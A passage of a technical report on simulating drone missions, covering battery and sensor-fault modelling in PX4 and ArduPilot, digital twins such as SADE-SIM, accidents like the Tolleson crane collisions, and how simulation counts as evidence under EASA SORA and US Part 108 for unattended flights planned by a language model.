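where *V*₀ is the voltage at rest, *I* is the current and *R* is the battery's internal resistance. A pack with a resting voltage of 14.8 volts and a resistance of 0.04 ohms drops to 13.6 volts at 30 amps. This gives the motors 408 watts.

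Cold raises the battery's internal resistance. If it doubles to 0.08 ohms, the motors must draw about 33.7 amps to get the same 408 watts, and the voltage falls to 12.1 volts. For a four-cell pack, that is 3.03 volts per cell instead of 3.4. A failsafe set to 3.3 volts per cell would trigger with the cold pack but not the warm one, although both hold the same charge.

Ageing also raises the battery's resistance and reduces its capacity. Suppose an old pack labelled 5 ampere-hours now holds only 4. After the drone has used 3 ampere-hours, a gauge that relies on the label shows 40% remaining, but the true figure is 25%.

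Drones have crashed because a battery misreported its charge or wasn't charged enough. In Manchester in 2018, a DJI Matrice 210 lost power and fell while hovering 260 feet (79 metres) above its take-off point, although its controller still displayed more than 12 minutes of flight time. The AAIB found that one of its batteries had reported too high a charge. In November 2023, Amazon lost an MK27-2 at Pendleton after someone fitted an insufficiently charged battery, according to the NTSB finding recorded by the Aviation Safety Network (ASN). A simulation that always starts with a full and accurately measured battery can't reveal either problem.

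### Simulated batteries in PX4 and ArduPilot

According to PX4's *Simulate Failsafes*, the simulated battery's charge falls to 50% by default and stays there, so that low-battery reactions don't interrupt other tests. PX4's usual low-battery thresholds are 15%, 7% and 5%, so none of them triggers. A generated mission that needs twice the drone's real flight time would still finish in this simulation.

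The tester can lower the minimum charge with `SIM_BAT_MIN_PCT` and change the drain rate with `SIM_BAT_DRAIN`, but the drain may still be unrealistic. Magnus observed in *PX4 SITL measure time in the air as a product of power* that the simulated charge fell at a constant rate, regardless of thrust or payload. In that case, a minute of flying into a strong headwind uses no more charge than a minute of hovering.

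PX4's developers had reasons for keeping the battery model simple. In the forum thread *Why in SITL, battery doesn't drop below 61%*, someone replied that the current depends on the motors, propellers and weight, and added, "We want unlimited flight time." The minimum charge may not apply in every setup. A user in *COM_LOW_BAT_ACT & battery management* describes simulated drones in Gazebo that landed after their batteries quickly ran low.

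ArduPilot's built-in simulator calculates the current from the motors' work, subtracts the charge used and reduces the voltage according to the battery's resistance, so flying harder drains the battery faster. But the standard quadcopter starts with a battery capacity of zero, which means unlimited. The tester has to enter a real capacity before the charge can run out. To simulate a cold or old pack, the tester also has to raise the resistance and, for an old pack, lower the capacity.

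A simulator that looks more realistic doesn't necessarily model the battery more accurately. Project AirSim reports the charge and the estimated time remaining, but according to IAMAI's *Battery sensor*, the feature "is not meant to help with battery modeling".

With PX4, an operator can still usefully test battery drain by measuring how long the real drone hovers, setting the simulated battery to drain in that time and lowering its minimum charge to zero. A second run with a faster drain would allow for wind or an old battery. These runs could also expose faults such as DroneServer's battery-unit error, since the charge would fall low enough that the return rule should take effect.

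### Injecting faults

PX4 lets a tester disturb sensor data during a flight. The command `failure gps off` stops the GPS data, and `failure gps ok` restores it. The feature is off by default, so the tester first has to enable it with the setting `SYS_FAILURE_EN`.

PX4's *System Failure Injection* lists the faults that work in each simulator. Accelerometers and gyroscopes have the most options, and the development version can add a constant bias, random noise or a growing drift to their readings. For the compass, barometer and distance sensor, the tester can only stop the data or freeze it at one value. The table compares the available faults with those in the four British and American accidents that involved wrong data.

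| Accident | Wrong information | Nearest fault in PX4 | What it can't reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallsend | Wrong compass heading | Compass off or frozen | A heading error of the tester's choice |
| Pendleton | Altitude far too low | Distance sensor off or frozen | A sudden drop to almost zero |
| Manchester | Battery charge too high | Battery charge too low | Power loss with plenty of charge displayed |
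| Durham | Position and altitude errors from vibration | Accelerometer bias, noise or drift | Vibration from a worn motor |

The timing of a fault can sometimes make up for the limited choice. A compass frozen during a straight climb stays correct until the drone turns, and after a 90-degree turn it is wrong by 90 degrees. A distance sensor frozen at 66 metres reads too high as the drone descends. One frozen before take-off would read near zero throughout the flight, which is closer to the Pendleton fault, although the drone might react to it long before landing.

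The command can also fail without warning. PX4 accepts a request to switch off the airspeed sensor in SIH, its small built-in simulator, but nothing happens. A tester who checked only the reply would conclude that the drone had coped with the failure.

PX4's two pages also differ on what `failure gps wrong` does. According to *Simulate Failsafes*, it moves the reported position by about 111 kilometres. According to *System Failure Injection*, it leaves the position unchanged and alters the reported fix quality and jamming status. The pages may refer to different versions. Neither behaviour would test slow spoofing, because the estimator would immediately reject a 111-kilometre jump and the other behaviour doesn't move the position at all. One page also lists a failed radio signal as something the tester can simulate, while the other lists it among the commands that PX4 rejects.

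ArduPilot simulates faults through adjustable parameters instead of a fixed list of fault types. A tester can change them during the flight to disable GPS, offset its position or lower the battery voltage. A short script can also increase the position offset gradually. Adding 0.000009 degrees of latitude per second moves the reported position north at about 1 metre per second, as a spoofer might. The script should change the reported velocity as well, or the estimator could detect that the position is changing while the reported speed is zero.

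PX4 testers can produce the same error by changing the GPS messages that the simulator sends, but this takes more programming. They can first test the response to a complete loss of position in PX4's *Failsafe Simulation*, a web page that runs the drone's actual failsafe code. The tester selects the vehicle type and the failed conditions, and the page shows the resulting action. The page has no sensor model, so it can't show whether the estimator would detect the problem.

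A simulated flight may show no GPS trouble only because nobody injected a GPS fault, which takes one command. Testing for multipath near a particular wall is harder and could require a new GNSS model. An operator should record whether a fault went untested because nobody injected it or because the simulator lacked a model for it, and should confirm from the trace that each injected fault changed the sensor data.

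No published study appears to have injected these faults in PX4 or ArduPilot and compared the traces with logs of the same failures in real flights. Chambers and colleagues tested SaFUZZ's faults outdoors but left out the one caused by GPS noise. Logs of accidental failures could provide the missing comparison. If a drone lost its compass in flight, a researcher could recreate the wind and the pilot's inputs in simulation, inject the compass error at the recorded moment and compare the two paths. If the real drone drifted away while the simulated one landed, either the simulated compass error or failsafe settings would differ from those of the real flight.

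## SADE-SIM: rehearsing over a digital copy of a real place

A drone with working sensors and a full battery can still hit something that the simulated site leaves out. Most of the rehearsals described so far used generic worlds, whose roads, towers or boxes don't match any real location. A generic world is good enough to test whether a program can fly a square or react to a lost signal, but it can't show whether a list of coordinates clears the trees at a particular farm, because those trees aren't in it.

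A digital twin is a simulated copy of the real site, built from survey or map data, which its owner tries to keep current. In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for a copy that both receives data from the real world and sends commands back to the drones. They call a copy that only receives data a "digital shadow". In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025), the twin is mainly a copy of the aircraft, with its sensor calibration and maintenance history, but an operator needs a copy of the site to find out whether a route is clear.

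### From survey data to a solid scene

The most detailed twins start with a survey flight. A drone photographs the site from many overlapping positions, and a photogrammetry program finds the same points in several photos and calculates their positions from the viewing angles. It joins these points into a surface of small triangles. The surveyor then georeferences the model, which gives each point real coordinates, usually by precisely measuring the positions of a few marks on the ground and aligning the model with them.

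The physics engine also needs collision geometry, a simpler set of solid shapes, because a simulated drone would fly straight through a wall that was only visual. Finally, someone adds airspace zones, such as a no-fly area, as invisible volumes.

Without a survey flight, the developers have to rely on public map data. Russell Bernal and colleagues combine US government elevation data, which has one height every 1 to 10 metres, with a satellite image in which a neural network labels woodland, water, roads and buildings. All the heights come from the government data, which describes the bare ground, so the model includes the locations of buildings but not their heights. In this model, the faulty warehouse plan would appear to clear everything by 20 metres.

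*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a digital twin with more solid objects in it. Its developers took the buildings from an existing 3D model of the area. They marked forests and bushes in satellite images, and a program filled those areas with generated plants, so the forests are in the right place but the individual trees are invented. That was enough for developing a system that finds its position from the shape of the landscape, but it would be a poor test of whether a drone clears the tallest tree.

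### DroneReqValidator

SADE-SIM's predecessor is DroneReqValidator, the AirSim-based platform that includes DroneWiS. *DroneReqValidator* (Zhang, Shivalingaiah and Agrawal, 2023) describes the platform's four maps. Blocks is a plain scene for quick tests, City Park is a realistic-looking urban scene, Chicago Scanning copies the real city, and Cesium streams satellite images and terrain for real locations around the world. The user sets pass criteria, such as the maximum deviation from the route or the minimum distance between drones, and the platform checks them during the flight.

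Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles*, used it before two real deployments of Drone Response, the system in which SaFUZZ later found faults. For an active airbase, they rehearsed six drones filming people from three stations, at least 10 metres apart and in winds of up to 25 miles per hour (11 metres per second). For a crowded beach, they rehearsed a search with four drones ahead of a water-rescue demonstration in August 2022. They evaluated whether developers could set up realistic tests and whether the platform caught faults that the researchers had planted. They did not set out to measure how closely the real flights matched the simulated ones.

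Using real places also created a new problem. Zhang and colleagues noticed small differences between a drone's real movement and its movement in the 3D scene. Heights from Google Maps also sometimes differed from those in Cesium, so simulated drones flew below the ground.

### How SADE-SIM keeps two simulators aligned

*SADE-SIM* (Vadnala, Parzianello and colleagues, 2026) splits the simulation between two programs. Gazebo calculates the drones' motion and most of their sensor readings, with PX4 running in software-in-the-loop simulation. Unreal, with the Cesium add-on, draws the city and supplies the camera images.

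Both programs measure positions from the same origin, a real point in WGS84, the coordinate system that GPS uses. Gazebo sends each drone's position and orientation to Unreal 1,000 times a second. Distances north of the origin are positive in Gazebo but negative in the Cesium scene, so a drone 50 metres north has to be placed at −50 in the scene. Without the sign change, that drone's camera images would come from a point 100 metres away from it.

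Before the flight, SADE-SIM scans the surface heights of the Cesium scene and saves them. During the flight, it looks up the height at each drone's position and places a small flat collision surface there. This works well for landing on a roof or following a hillside.

Vadnala and colleagues don't explain what Gazebo does when a drone reaches a wall. In the warehouse mission, the surface under the drone would stay at ground level until the drone crossed the wall, then jump to the roof, 10 metres above the drone. An operator could avoid relying on Gazebo's behaviour here by writing a test oracle that compares the drone's altitude with the saved surface height and fails any flight in which the drone is lower.

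SADE-SIM also divides the air into a grid of cells, or voxels. Each cell holds a wind vector, calculated as in DroneWiS, and two satellite counts. One is the number of satellites with a clear line to the cell, and the other is the number whose signals might also arrive by reflection. A simulated receiver reads the cell at the drone's position, so its accuracy can get worse in a narrow street and recover above the roofs.

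The user draws restricted zones on a map. A Python program controls each drone and must request permission from a simulated airspace service before the drone enters a zone. If the service grants entry, it sets a time limit and conditions, such as a minimum altitude. If it refuses, the program must make the drone hold position, return to launch or fly somewhere else. The program can contain any code, so a user could rehearse a program written by a language model, although Vadnala and colleagues don't mention doing so.

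### Thirty-two drones over Chicago

The case study simulates an emergency at a museum in downtown Chicago. The fleet has five public safety drones, ten journalists' drones and 17 recreational drones. The service admits only the public safety drones. The recreational drones fly to random destinations, so they approach the zone at unplanned places and times.

The public safety drones entered the zone and stayed above the required 350 feet (107 metres), while the other drones turned away at its boundary. Gazebo kept running at 1,000 steps a second with all 32 drones in the air.

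This shows that the platform can run a large fleet and that the zone service and the pilot program work together. It was an easy test of the zone rules, though. One program controlled the whole fleet and always requested permission before entering a zone, so no drone in the scenario broke the rules.

The paper reports no results for wind or satellite errors, and no real drone flew the mission, so the accuracy of the simulated Chicago remains untested. Vadnala and colleagues say an earlier framework showed that this kind of shared coordinate system is effective. But the DroneReqValidator paper they cite lists coordinate and height mismatches as a problem its developers were still working on.

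### Four map errors and a 5-metre margin

A digital twin can place the whole site slightly to one side of its true position. It can also get the heights wrong by mixing two vertical datums, the zero levels from which people measure height. GPS measures height from a smooth mathematical surface, while most maps measure it from mean sea level, and in much of the world the two differ by tens of metres. An error that large is usually obvious because the simulated drone starts underground or in mid-air. A 1-metre error left over from an imperfect conversion is much easier to miss.

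Reconstruction also tends to round off sharp edges and lose thin objects. Even if the 3D scene includes a wire, a later scan can miss it. A cable 2 centimetres thick, running parallel to the DroneWiS grid, would block a scan line in only about 4% of the positions the cable could occupy, so the scan would usually treat it as empty air. Missing the cable hardly matters for simulating wind, but it would matter to anyone who reused the grid to detect collisions.

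Thin cables do cause accidents. FLYING reports that in November 2025, an Amazon delivery drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden. It landed safely with damaged propellers.

Suppose a mission crosses a row of trees on a hillside, 5 metres above the highest treetop in the twin. The errors in this table are assumed, not measured:

| Error | Assumed size | Clearance lost |
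|---|---|---|
| Map offset | 2 metres sideways, on a slope that rises 1 metre in 4 | 0.5 m |
| Vertical datum | 1 metre left after conversion | 1.0 m |
| Smoothed edges | Treetop rounded off by 1 metre | 1.0 m |
| Missing thin branches | 1.5 metres above the solid part of the crown | 1.5 m |
| Total | | 4.0 m |

The real clearance would be 1 metre. The offset and the datum error could add clearance instead, but smoothing and missing branches always reduce it. A missing wire can stand well above everything in the twin and use up the whole margin by itself.

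Errors in the drone's own altitude estimate add to this. At a flat farm field in Michigan, where the terrain model put the ground at 274 to 275 metres above sea level, Russell Bernal and colleagues found that one of their drones estimated its starting altitude at 280 metres. In another test on the same day, it gave 270 and then 272 metres. The drone's estimates varied by up to 10 metres, so much of the error must have come from them and not from the map.

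A drone whose altitude reading is 5 to 6 metres too high flies 5 to 6 metres too low when its plan gives altitudes above sea level. In the hillside example, it would hit the tree 4 to 5 metres below the top. Measuring altitudes from the launch point would cancel both this constant error and the datum error, leaving 2 metres of clearance, as long as the reading didn't drift during the flight.

The sideways errors in Michigan were smaller in the air, about 1 metre for one hovering drone and 0.3 metres for another. But during tests in a small gully, when the satellites were badly placed, a drone repeatedly flew too far to the left and once nearly crashed into trees.

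An operator can account for these errors by making every obstacle in the twin taller and wider by the estimated total error and rerunning the mission. The hillside plan would pass with trees 4 metres taller, but would fail if another 6 metres were added for error in the altitude reading.

### The crane at Tolleson

Even a twin accurate to the centimetre describes the site only as it was when it was surveyed. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. Amazon has permission to fly these deliveries beyond visual line of sight, where the remote pilot can't see the aircraft directly, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2024).

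NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent website's copy of the National Transportation Safety Board's record, gives the timeline. The mobile crane arrived at 5:30. At about 6:58, Amazon's ground crew made the first of its two daily rooftop scans and saw no obstructions. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49, before the next scan, which was due at about midday.

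Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crane was raised after the morning scan. But it had already been on the site for almost an hour and a half when the crew looked. A survey at 6:58 could have accurately recorded it as a low vehicle. A more cautious digital twin would have represented any parked crane as fully raised, which for this model is up to 300 feet (92 metres).

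The heights in the record are not quite consistent. The first drone's last recorded altitude was about 200 feet (61 metres), as planned, and the crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197 feet (60 metres). If both figures were exact, the drone would have passed just above the crane, but the operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet (46 to 50 metres). The recording stopped about 150 feet short of the crane, so the drone may have descended afterwards, or one of the heights may be wrong. The record gives no probable cause.

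The second drone took off at 9:56, seven minutes after the first collision, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). Another rehearsal just before that take-off would have passed if it had used the morning's map. A rule that stopped launches on the route once the first drone lost contact would have prevented the second collision without any simulation.

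Neither record mentions a language model, but a generated plan would have carried the same risk, because checking it against the old map could not have revealed the crane. SADE-SIM has a similar weakness. It takes several minutes to prepare a new location, then saves the result and reuses it when the user returns. Vadnala and colleagues don't describe an expiry date for the saved data, so an operator would need to set one.

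### Comparing a twin with the real site

The most direct way to test a twin is to fly the same mission in it and at the real site, then measure the difference. Russell Bernal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Valencia and colleagues that did this with a simulated Andean mountain region. They say the simulated and real flight paths agreed strongly, even in gusts, but don't say how far apart the paths were.

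*AgiPIX* (2026) does report how far a drone strayed from its planned path, both in simulation and in reality. The drone, which inspects buildings from the inside, flew a figure of eight and a spiral at up to 6 metres per second, and a motion-capture system measured its real position. It was typically 6 centimetres off the path in the simulated figure of eight and 14 in the real one. For the spiral, the distances were 4 and 10 centimetres. The real errors were two to three times as large as the simulated ones, but still small. However, the simulated scene doesn't appear to have been a copy of the test room, and the tests didn't involve outdoor wind or satellite positioning.

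These figures measure how well the drone follows its path, but they don't test the map. Two flights could match to within 10 centimetres even if the twin were missing a tree beside the route. Before the first close pass, the operator could check the map by measuring the positions and heights of a few real obstacles, including the thinnest, and comparing them with the twin.

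## Simulation evidence in European and American flight approval

Even with an accurate map and a successful rehearsal, an operator usually needs official permission to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). That permission doesn't automatically cover an unattended flight, because the remote pilot of a BVLOS flight may still follow the drone on a screen and take over, while nobody is ready to do so in an unattended one.

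In the European Union, simple low-risk flights need no individual approval, and some common operations have ready-made risk assessments. For most other flights, the operator works through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, released version 2.5 in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted it for the EU in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

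SORA aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For flights in mostly uncontrolled airspace, it also aims for fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million hours. SORA doesn't cover damage to infrastructure. Neither target measures whether the drone carries out its mission correctly, so a drone that photographs the wrong field can meet both.

### The risk of a nightly inspection

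Suppose a company wants a drone to inspect its solar farm every night with nobody watching. Each evening, a language model writes a new list of waypoints that takes the drone to the panels that produced too little power that day. The drone is 0.9 metres across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second.

The company first defines three zones. The flight geography is the space where the drone flies normally. The contingency volume is the space around it where the drone should turn back or land if something goes wrong. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around both, where the drone should come down if it leaves the contingency volume.

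Simulation can help size the contingency volume. If the drone crosses the inner boundary at 10 metres per second, takes one second to react and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it travels 10 metres while reacting and 20 metres while braking. Allowing 3 metres for position error and 2 metres for map error brings the total to 35 metres. The company could repeat the calculation in a simulator with a strong tailwind.

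The ground risk class depends on the drone's size, its top speed, and the highest population density in these zones. The table gives EASA's values for the two smallest drone sizes.

| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 metre and 25 m/s | Up to 3 metres and 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None except people involved in the flight | 1 | 1 |
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 |
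| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 |
| More than 50,000 | 7 | 8 |

If the buffer includes a few houses, with about 400 people per square kilometre, the class is 4. Planning a slow flight doesn't lower the class, because it depends on the fastest speed the drone can be commanded to fly. A drone of the same size with a top speed of 30 metres per second would be in class 5.

The company can then subtract points for measures that protect people, including one point for sheltering if most people are indoors and the drone is unlikely to break through a roof. This deduction seems reasonable at night and lowers the class to 3.

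The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft are very unlikely, to d, where they are common. If the solar farm is in class b, the company also needs a way to detect other aircraft during a BVLOS flight and avoid them, usually by descending quickly.

The two classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. The ground risk class used here is the one that remains after protective measures. A higher SAIL requires stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control.

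| Air risk class | Ground risk 1 or 2 | Ground risk 3 | Ground risk 4 | Ground risk 5 | Ground risk 6 | Ground risk 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The inspection is at level II. If the authority rejected the argument about sheltering, it would be at level III.

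### How much evidence each level requires

SORA has 17 safety objectives, covering areas such as maintenance, training, the radio link and operating procedures. Each has a low, medium or high level of robustness, which is the lower of its levels of integrity (how much a measure reduces risk) and assurance (how well the company has proved it). A return-to-launch procedure that works in every wind still has low robustness if the company has only declared that it works.

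For low assurance, a declaration is usually enough. For medium assurance, the company needs supporting evidence, and for high assurance, the authority or an organisation it appoints checks the claim.

At level II, the company has to meet 11 of the 17 objectives. Ten need only low robustness, and the one for operating procedures needs medium. At level III, 16 objectives apply, and only the one for operating procedures needs high robustness. This matters for rehearsals because EASA explicitly accepts simulation as evidence for some of these procedures.

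The aircraft needs separate evidence. Up to level III, the authority may accept the designer's statement that the drone meets the design requirements. EASA's *Medium robustness airworthiness requirements* provides the methods and declaration forms for level III. At level IV, EASA must verify the design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, as an airliner does.

### When simulation counts as evidence

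At level I, the operator can declare that its procedures are adequate but still has to test the emergency ones. At level II, it has to prove that both its contingency and emergency procedures work. Contingency procedures cover problems that arise while the drone is still under control, such as a weakening radio signal. Emergency procedures apply after the operator has lost control.

The operator can prove these procedures with flight tests, simulation, or another method the authority accepts. EASA allows simulation only if its representativeness, meaning how closely it matches real flight, is "proven valid for the intended purpose".

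At level III and above, the authority or its appointed organisation also validates the procedures, flight tests and simulations. Flight tests of the procedures must cover everything the drone may do in service, or be demonstrably more demanding. The wording leaves some doubt about whether an operator could still prove its contingency and emergency procedures by simulation alone, so it would be wise to ask the authority before relying on this.

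The condition for level II doesn't specify how many real flights to compare with the simulation or how closely they have to match. But its phrase "for the intended purpose" suggests that an operator can't validate a simulator once for every use. When Chambers and colleagues retried SaFUZZ's simulated faults outdoors, both take-off faults reappeared but two of the geofence faults didn't. A simulator that provides good evidence for a take-off procedure could therefore provide poor evidence for one involving a geofence.

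The solar company could validate its lost-signal procedure by cutting the radio link at three points during real flights. If the drone's path, height, flight time and battery use closely matched the simulation, the company could then simulate signal loss at 20 points in eight wind directions, for a total of 160 flights. At least one of the three real tests should be difficult, such as a return from the far corner of the site in a headwind, because three easy returns in calm air would provide little evidence of whether the battery lasts in strong wind.

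Testing the low-battery procedure requires a different comparison. In PX4, the company would first have to lower the simulated battery's minimum charge.

Up to level IV, the operator can also meet the objective for procedures with enough real flight hours, as long as it follows the written procedures and covers the whole range of intended operations. For level III, this takes 3,000 hours. If the drone never lost control in that time, this would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below one loss of control per 1,000 hours. A single drone making one half-hour inspection a night would need more than 16 years to fly that many hours.

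### What the solar company could simulate

The table groups the company's main claims by the evidence they need. It is an interpretation of the rules for this example, not an official list.

| Claim | What simulation can contribute | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays in its approved zones | Stopping distances, reactions to a geofence, strong winds | Design evidence and real tests at a boundary |
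| Contingency procedures work | Many positions, winds and moments of failure | Real flights to validate the simulation |
| Emergency procedures work | The path of a falling drone and its landing area | Validation of the simulation, and tests of any parachute or device that stops the motors |
| The night's plan avoids obstacles | A rehearsal in a digital twin | A current survey of the site |
| The aircraft is reliable | Some software faults | Design data, maintenance records and flight experience |
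| The radio link covers the site | A rough prediction of weak spots | Measurements at the site |
| Few people or aircraft are nearby | Almost nothing | Population maps and airspace data |

Containment, which means keeping the drone within its zones, has its own requirements. The company must consider the land within at least 5 kilometres of the contingency volume, in case the drone flies away. For a small drone at level II, low containment is enough if this area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of 40,000 or more gathers within 1 kilometre. If a festival with 60,000 visitors opened next to the solar farm, the company would need medium containment or have to stop flying until the festival ended.

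At level III, low containment would be enough even during the festival, because a drone at that level needs stronger evidence that it will stay under control and so should fly away less often.

Containment depends partly on the aircraft's design, so testing a geofence in simulation can't prove it by itself. If the real autopilot runs in the simulator, the test can show whether the software reacts to a position outside the boundary, but not whether the real drone will determine its position correctly or whether its motors will stop on command. If the company claims high containment, the authority should require a drone whose containment EASA has verified.

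### Flying with nobody watching

SORA doesn't rule out a flight in which nobody can intervene, and EASA notes that a highly automated drone may be able to fly this way. The operator must still name a remote pilot responsible for the flight, and the crew needs a way to monitor the radio link continuously. At levels II and III, an alarm that sounds when the signal gets weak can be enough.

The solar company therefore has two options. It could keep a worker on call to receive the alarms and order the drone to land. The flight would then be BVLOS but not unattended, because someone could take over. Otherwise, the company would have to automate every reaction that its procedures now leave to a person, and convince the authority that the automation works.

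At Wallsend, the pilots could have steered the drifting drone with the sticks, although they didn't. In an unattended flight, no one could carry out a procedure that ends with a pilot taking the sticks. A useful simulation for the company would therefore run each failure until the drone lands, without human input. If the simulated drone is still drifting when the test ends, the procedure has failed, even if the drone hasn't hit anything.

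### Approving an operation when the plan changes every night

An authority approves an operation with a particular kind of aircraft, set procedures and limits. The language model writes a new plan every evening after that approval, so the company would seem to need a new approval for each one.

SORA is more flexible because EASA allows the flight geography to be either a narrow corridor around one route or a larger volume for many similar flights with changing paths. The solar company could therefore ask for approval to fly anywhere within a volume over its panels. A new plan could use the same approval if it stayed inside the volume and followed the approved procedures.

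Ordinary code can check most of this without a language model. It can convert every altitude to the same reference height and calculate whether any line between waypoints crosses the boundary. It can also add a margin, based on simulated and real flights, where the drone could cut a corner or overshoot a turn.

But a plan can stay inside the volume and still be dangerous. If the approved volume in the warehouse mission ran from the ground to 100 metres and included the warehouse, the faulty plan would pass the boundary check, but the drone would hit the wall. The company could prevent this by excluding its buildings, with a margin around each one, from the flight geography, or by rehearsing each plan in a digital twin.

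Rehearsal would also fit into the approved procedures, since EASA requires them to cover flight planning. The company could write a procedure under which the drone launches only if:

1. every part of the route is within the approved volume;
2. the plan passes a simulated flight with the current map and the forecast wind;
3. the plan on the drone has the same hash as the rehearsed one;
4. the aircraft, firmware and settings match the approved configuration.

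Simulation provides evidence before approval that the contingency and emergency procedures work, and it is used after approval to check each new plan. A simulator good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for the other. For example, a simulator with no buildings could accurately predict the drone's stopping distance but be useless for checking whether the night's route is clear.

The authority would also need to know how often the checks pass a bad plan. If 2% of the generated plans are dangerous and the checks miss 10% of those, the drone would fly an average of 0.73 dangerous plans over 365 nights. With the 25% false-acceptance rate that Astu and colleagues measured for AeroEval's judge, it would fly almost two. A demonstration with only good plans would not measure the checks' false-acceptance rate, but the company could measure it by deliberately giving them faulty plans, including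 some with small errors such as a wrong altitude frame.

### Is the language model part of the approved system?

Whether a generated mission counts as a change to the aircraft probably depends on what the model writes. A waypoint list is closer to data than to software, because the same autopilot carries out every list and the approved configuration stays the same. The operator still has to check each list but doesn't have to treat it as a change to the aircraft.

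A generated program is harder to classify. If it runs during the flight and determines when the drone turns back, it does part of the flight software's job, so a new program every night could count as a nightly software change. EASA addresses software changes in its declaration form for equipment that reduces the harm of a crash, such as parachutes. It tells companies to consider whether a change could unintentionally affect other functions. If the change might affect compliance, the company has to check again and link its new documents to the new software version. Those instructions apply only to that equipment, but the same concern applies to a generated program that can switch flight modes.

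If the model commands the drone during flight, losing the internet connection could leave the drone without instructions, and an update by the model's provider could change how the model responds to the same sensor reading. An authority would have good reason to ask which model version the company tested and what the drone does if the model stops responding.

An outside company's model might also count as an external service. EASA's examples of such services include flight planning and related safety assessments, if the operation's safety depends on them. The operator declares at level II that the service performs well enough, and at level III needs supporting evidence, such as a contract that sets out the service's quality and availability.

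The solar company could argue that its safety doesn't depend on the model. If separate checks stop every dangerous plan, a bad answer from the model only causes a missed inspection. This argument is reasonable for a waypoint list, but the company would need strong evidence that the checks work, because safety would depend on them. The argument is much weaker for live commands, because the model can choose a dangerous action after the checks have finished. Fixed limits on speed, altitude and position would still help, but a command within those limits could still be unsafe near an obstacle.

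None of these provisions mentions language models, so the authority would have to decide how to apply them. At level II, EASA requires the designer to explain how the system works and how it limits the danger from likely failures if the authority or the designer identifies a new or complex feature with which the designer has very little experience. A model that flies the drone live could easily count as such a feature, but it is less clear whether one that writes waypoint lists on an office computer would.

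### Britain's own version

The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority helped develop SORA through JARUS but is not bound by EASA's version. ARPAS-UK, a British drone trade association, reported that the authority was preparing its own version of SORA 2.5 to replace the existing method for safety cases. British operators should therefore check the UK version before relying on EASA's conditions for simulation.

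### Waivers, flight hours and Part 108 in the United States

In the United States, most small commercial drones fly under the Part 107 rules, which normally require the pilot to keep the drone in sight. To fly beyond the pilot's sight, an operator can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a waiver, describing the planned flights and explaining how it will keep them safe. Simulation can support that explanation, but the waiver applies only to the operation the FAA approved.

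Type certification concerns the aircraft itself. For some drones, the FAA has relied largely on durability and reliability testing, in which the real aircraft has to fly many hours under realistic conditions without a serious failure. Simulation can help the manufacturer prepare, but it is a poor substitute for those hours because it only reproduces problems such as motor wear or loose connectors if someone has modelled them.

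The FAA proposed a third route, Part 108, in August 2025. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) describes it as a replacement for the slow waiver system. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that it would sit alongside Part 107 and let qualified operators make routine BVLOS flights without a waiver for each case.

Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards accepted by the FAA instead of obtaining a type certificate, so the role of simulation in proving the design would depend largely on those standards. Operators would have to train their staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems against cyberattacks, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* adds that they would need approval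 for the area, would have to complete certain checks before each flight and would normally stay below 400 feet (122 metres).

Area approval would suit the solar company because its route could change every night within the same area. But operators would also have to follow the manufacturer's instructions. If those instructions allowed only waypoint missions from the manufacturer's own software, the company couldn't let a language model send commands directly to the drone. A related proposal, Part 146, would regulate outside services that support BVLOS flights. Its final wording would determine whether it covers a language model that plans routes.

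The final rule has missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 set by a presidential order, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. In January, the FAA instead reopened the public consultation on how drones and crewed aircraft should detect and give way to each other. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July. Its contents were not public, but a senior Department of Transportation official told an industry meeting that month that the final version would be very close to what the public had already seen.

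The FAA has a legal deadline of 7 December 2026 for its Part 108 rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule was still under review as that date approached. Until it takes effect, an American version of the solar company would need a waiver or another existing form of approval. In a waiver application, the company could describe the volume, the limits and the checks on each plan instead of a single route, but the FAA would have to agree that these were enough to keep a changing mission safe.

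## How many clean simulated flights would justify an unattended one

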